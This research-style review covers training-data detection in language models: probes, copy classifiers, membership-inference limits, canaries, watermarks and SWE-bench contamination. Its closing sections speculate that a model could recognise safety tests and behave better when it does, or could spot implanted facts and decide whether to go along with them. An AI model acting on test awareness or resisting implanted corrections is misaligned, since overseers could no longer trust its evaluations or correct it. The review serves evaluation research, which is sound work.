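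For ordinary text, the cleanest design would train two copies of a model on opposite halves of a random split, so that exactly one copy has seen each text. Both copies would then be asked about every text. If they judged only from the text itself, they would give the same answer and one would be wrong, so their overall accuracy would be exactly 50%. Accuracy reliably above that must come from the difference in training. The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues come close to this design, since one model in each pair trained on the inserted texts and the other didn't. These models may need further training before they can answer such questions. That training should use neither the inserted texts nor any labels for what the models have seen, because it could otherwise teach the models the ability that the experiment is testing for.

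## What such self-knowledge would mean for trust

A familiarity signal can be useful even if the model can't report it. A separate probe can read the activations and warn the user, make the model decline to answer, or start a web search. The probe can detect exposure, difficulty or the year of a headline, as long as it predicts which answers will be wrong. Its predictions must also stay accurate when the queries change, and Ji and colleagues' hallucination probe did much worse on new kinds of task. If a classifier that reads only the text does equally well, there is no reason to use activations.

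### How often a warning is right

Suppose a probe flags 80% of unseen queries (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of seen queries unflagged (its specificity). Ji and colleagues' accuracy of about 80% would mean roughly this if the error rate were the same for both groups. If 5% of queries are unseen, then in every 1,000 queries the probe flags 40 of the 50 unseen ones and 190 of the 950 seen ones. Only 40 of its 230 flags, or about 17%, are correct.

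The odds that a warning is right are

(share unseen / share seen) × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

If 5% of queries are unseen, and a probe flags 80% of those and 20% of the seen ones, the odds that a warning is correct are 5/95 × 80/20 = 4/19, or four correct warnings for every 19 false ones. A much larger share of the same probe's warnings is correct where unseen queries are common.

| Share of queries that are unseen | Warnings per 1,000 queries | Warnings that are right | Unflagged queries that are unseen |
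|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 206 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 230 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 320 | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 500 | 80% | 20% |

Whether 17% is good enough depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with the burden of a web search. Suppose for simplicity that the model is wrong on every unseen query and right on every seen one, and that a search always corrects it. With 5% of queries unseen, searching after each warning is worthwhile if a wrong answer is worse than the burden of about six searches (230/40). If it is worse than that of 77 searches (770/10), searching for the unflagged queries is worthwhile too, and the probe is no longer needed. A wrong answer might fall below this range for a film trivia service and above it for a medical one.

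Models also get some seen queries wrong and some unseen ones right, so it is better to train the probe to predict errors. Errors are often more common than unseen queries, which raises the share of warnings that are correct. If the model gets 30% of queries wrong and the probe predicts errors with 80% sensitivity and specificity, 63% of its warnings are correct.

### Predicting copied text

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ISACL*, tested a warning system that predicts copying instead of errors. A developer may have a licence to train on a novel but not to distribute it. The system tries to detect, before the model has written anything, that it is about to reproduce protected text. The classifier's training works as follows:

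1. The model reads a passage from a well-known work of fiction and continues it.
2. The experimenters compare the continuation with the real next lines using Rouge-L, the measure of shared wording that Ji and colleagues also used.
3. They label the 10% of passages with the most overlap as leaks and the 10% with the least as safe, and discard the rest. They repeat this with 20% and 30%.
4. They average the last layer's activations over the passage and train a classifier on the result, with the same gated design that Ji and colleagues used.

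The table gives the accuracy of this classifier. The last column shows how well the language model itself judged the risk when the experimenters asked it to.

| Model | Top and bottom 10% | Top and bottom 20% | Top and bottom 30% | Asking the model, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.5% | 78.1% | 73.7% | 50.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 70.8% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 55.7% |

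A second version also retrieves related text from a database of protected works, which adds one to seven percentage points in the 30% condition.

Accuracy falls as the experimenters discard fewer passages, and even the 30% condition leaves out the middle 40%. A working system would have to classify those too, so its accuracy would probably be lower. The labels are also relative, so if a model rarely copies anything, some passages in its top 30% may contain little copying.

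Zhang, Su and colleagues also had Llama-3.1-70B continue passages from books published in 2025, after its training cut-off. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.11, and no passage exceeded 0.20. They concluded that they couldn't train a classifier on these passages, because there were no leaks to label. But they could have run the existing classifier on them to count false alarms, since any warning would have been false.

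False alarms matter because copying is probably rare in ordinary use. Suppose one response in 1,000 would copy a protected passage, and the classifier is right 94.5% of the time on both kinds of response (the larger Llama model's accuracy with the database, in the 30% condition). Then only 1.7% of its warnings would be correct, and blocking every flagged response would annoy many users for little benefit. The classifier might be more useful as a first filter. On Llama-3.1-8B, it takes 0.06 seconds per passage, while writing the continuation and comparing it with the original takes 0.43 seconds. A system could run the slower check only on flagged responses, before showing them to anyone.

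### Proving that a model trained on a text

A warning from this system doesn't prove that the model trained on the book. The labels are based on what the model writes, so a novel that it trained on but can't recite counts as safe, while a famous passage can count as a leak even if the model learned it from quotations on the web.

In a copyright or privacy dispute, a false alarm is a false accusation. The claimant has to show that exposure caused the signal, and usually that it was exposure to the exact text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no membership test can show this for a large commercial model. Their argument has four premises:

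1. A test result is convincing only if the test would rarely give the same result for a model that had not trained on the text.
2. This false positive rate is a probability over possible models. One would have to train repeatedly on the same data without the text x and count how often the test still accused the developer: FPR = P(T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained without x). Here f is the model, T is the test's score, and S is the range of scores that counts as proof.
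3. Outsiders can't train such models, because they know neither the data nor the training procedure. Even if they knew both, it would cost too much.
4. Running the test on other texts with the one existing model doesn't measure the same probability.

The fourth premise is the least obvious. Suppose a model not trained on a text x has a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 otherwise, but always has a loss of 1 on other unseen texts. A test that classifies a text as training data whenever the loss is below 0.5 has a false positive rate of 50% for x. Someone who estimated that rate from the other texts would get 0%.

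If the comparison texts come from after the training cut-off, they can differ from the training texts simply because they are newer. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept that texts from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but a claimant who relies on this can test only work published in that short period, and the model may have seen little of it.

Maini and colleagues proposed testing whether a model has trained on a published text by comparing it with unpublished drafts. Final versions tend to be more polished than drafts, which could by itself make the model favour them. Even without that difference, publication leads other web pages to repeat details from the final version. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". If a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training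 data, the model would still assign the published version a higher probability, because it has trained on encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that it had trained on the books. Some writers who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it had trained on them, which has the same weakness.

The argument applies however the test computes its score, so an activation probe would have the same problem, as would a model's own statement that it had trained on a book.

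Banaei and colleagues could measure false positives because they controlled which documents their model saw. At a false positive rate of 1%, a test that compared the model with its exact twin still caught only about 3.8% of the seen documents. If the model had seen 5% of the documents, only 17% of those flagged would be ones it had seen. That share would be 0.8% if it had seen one document in 500, and 79% if it had seen half. These results are no better than the 80% probe's, because the ratio of sensitivity to false positives is about the same (3.8 against 4). So even where a claimant can measure the error rate, a single exposure usually leaves too little evidence to prove anything about one document.

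### Evidence that could count as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The simplest is a canary, a random string that the owner adds to a text before publishing it. For example, a newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in an article's web page. It later draws 999 other random numbers and ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss. If the newspaper accuses the developer only when its own number is among the k lowest, then

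FPR ≤ k / 1,000

so a place in the lowest ten keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%. This holds for any model, however it was trained, because a model that never saw the number has no reason to prefer it to the others. The string must be meaningless so that nobody quotes or discusses it elsewhere.

A canary rarely leads to a false accusation, but it may fail to detect real training. In CroissantLLM, detection was far from reliable even for sequences repeated 1,000 times. The owner might therefore have to repeat one canary across many pages, and a developer's data cleaning could remove it.

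A watermark spreads the random choice through the text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the software that produces the text slightly favours green ones. A model trained on enough of this text also tends to favour them. In one example, a passage contains 28 green tokens when about nine would be expected by chance, and the probability of getting that many by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues, training on watermarked text can be detected with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark. But an author can't add a canary or a watermark to a book that is already in the training data.

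For existing work, the remaining option is to get the model to reproduce a long passage from a short prompt. If every plausible continuation is about equally likely, the false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Fifty tokens of distinctive prose have so many alternatives that a chance match is practically impossible.

However, chance aside, a model may also recite a passage because it trained on partial copies. The retraining experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggests that partial copies alone can be enough. Reciting a passage therefore shows that the model trained on the passage's wording in some form, but not that the company used a particular copy of the book.

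### Proving it for a list of texts

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, accept that proof for a single text is out of reach. They instead produce a list of texts and limit the expected share of wrong entries. Their method compares each disputed text with n texts that are known to be unseen:

p = (1 + number of unseen texts with an equal or lower score) / (n + 1)

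A low score, such as a low loss, suggests that the model saw the text during training. If two of 99 unseen texts score as low as the disputed one, p is 0.03. A standard statistical procedure then sets how many of the texts with the lowest p-values can go on the list. On WikiMIA, with a 5% limit on the share of wrong entries, an average of 4.94% were wrong, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method.

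The guarantee requires the known unseen texts to be comparable to the disputed texts that the model did not train on. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest using recent news or private documents, but recent news would again differ from the disputed texts in date. A benchmark won't reveal this problem if both groups of unseen texts come from the same collection, as they presumably did here.

Banaei and colleagues show that a test for whether a model trained on a text can mislead when it compares different kinds of text. They compared sets of 13 research papers with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. Their model had trained on neither, but in more than 99.9% of trials the test wrongly concluded that it had trained on the papers.

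They also tried a similar list procedure on matched documents, half of which the model had seen in training. With each document's exact twin as the comparison and a score that adjusts for noise in each document, the procedure correctly named an average of 54 of 4,832 seen documents. Using a separate comparison group for each source raised this to 1,265, but it still found only 48 of the 1,982 seen research papers. The method can control its errors when the comparison texts match, but for long documents the list may be almost empty.

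A low error rate for the list also doesn't establish that the claim about any one work is correct. Liu, Zeng and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which Strike 3 Holdings alleges that Meta infringed the copyright of at least 2,396 films. If a list with a 5% error rate included that many works, about 120 of the entries would be wrong, and nobody would know which.

### When a model has seen the test

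To trust a benchmark score, we need to know whether seeing the test during training raised it. A model that remembers part of an answer can score higher even if it doesn't recognise the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a case. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a fix that must pass tests it can't see. The descriptions, the code and the original fixes are all public.

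OpenAI first noticed signs of exposure when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Exposure didn't necessarily cause that rise, but remembering the fixes for 31 tasks could raise a score by about as much.

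OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the original fix and 15 turns to get the model it was questioning to reveal details of it. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand. All three tested models reproduced an original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini gave the line numbers of a change.

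Zhang, Das and colleagues accept this kind of evidence for existing texts, and collecting it required no access to activations. It is more convincing for line numbers and comments than for short, obvious fixes, which a good programmer could guess. It also does not show whether the models learned the fixes from the benchmark or from the projects themselves, although either would make the score misleading.

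The audit doesn't give the share of tasks that each model had seen, so it can't show how much the scores were inflated. If a share e of the tasks is exposed, and exposure raises the success rate on them from a to b, the score rises by

e(b − a)

With e = 20%, a = 60% and b = 90%, the increase is 6 percentage points. OpenAI reports evidence that exposure made success more likely, but doesn't report how much more likely. To measure a and b properly, an experimenter would have to choose at random which tasks a model trains on.

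Exposure also made a fault in the benchmark harder to see. The auditors examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests, for instance, accept only a function with a particular name that the task description never gives. A model that has seen the original fix can pass such a test, while a better programmer that hasn't would probably fail.

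A benchmark's owner can tolerate more false alarms than a court can, since dropping a few unexposed tasks does little harm. But the false alarms shouldn't depend on difficulty. A loss test tends to flag predictable text, so if predictable tasks are also easier, removing the flagged tasks would lower every model's score. Writing new tasks avoids this problem but not others. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because OpenAI's probing found fewer signs of exposure there, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

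### Behaviour on familiar material

Models can also become familiar with safety tests. A model might refuse dangerous requests from a published test because it learned the approved replies to those requests, and then comply with a new dangerous request. Exposure to the test is enough for this to happen. More worryingly, a model might recognise the material, treat the situation as a test and behave better than it otherwise would. To do this, the model would have to use the familiarity signal, and the experiments on training exposure don't show that models use it on their own.

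If models can recognise any texts from training, published tests are likely to be among them, because people copy popular examples into papers, websites and other datasets. In this respect, the tests may be more like the texts that appeared dozens of times in the Hubble models' training data than like a document that appeared once.

Developers can check for both problems without knowing what the model recognises. They can write new requests that match the published ones in subject, format and difficulty, then compare the results. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 500 published requests and 90% of 500 new ones. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 90% rate would then be the better estimate of how often the model refuses new requests, whatever caused the difference.

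A model might also recognise facts that its developers added late in training. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on made-up documents that consistently supported a false claim. This could overwrite a belief the model already held. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether a strategic model could use the trace left by training order to spot such an implanted fact and decide whether to go along with it. They also ask whether finding one implanted fact could help a model find others from the same training stage, and whether developers could make implanted facts look old.

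All of this is speculation about what models might do. The measurements concern only when a model learned invented names. They don't test whether a model can detect or resist an implanted fact.

Recency alone would be a poor way to find implanted facts. If the last stage of training teaches a model 10,000 true facts and 10 false ones, even a perfect recency signal would mark all 10,010 as new. The model could narrow the search to recent facts that contradict older ones, but these would also include genuine updates, such as a change of prime minister.
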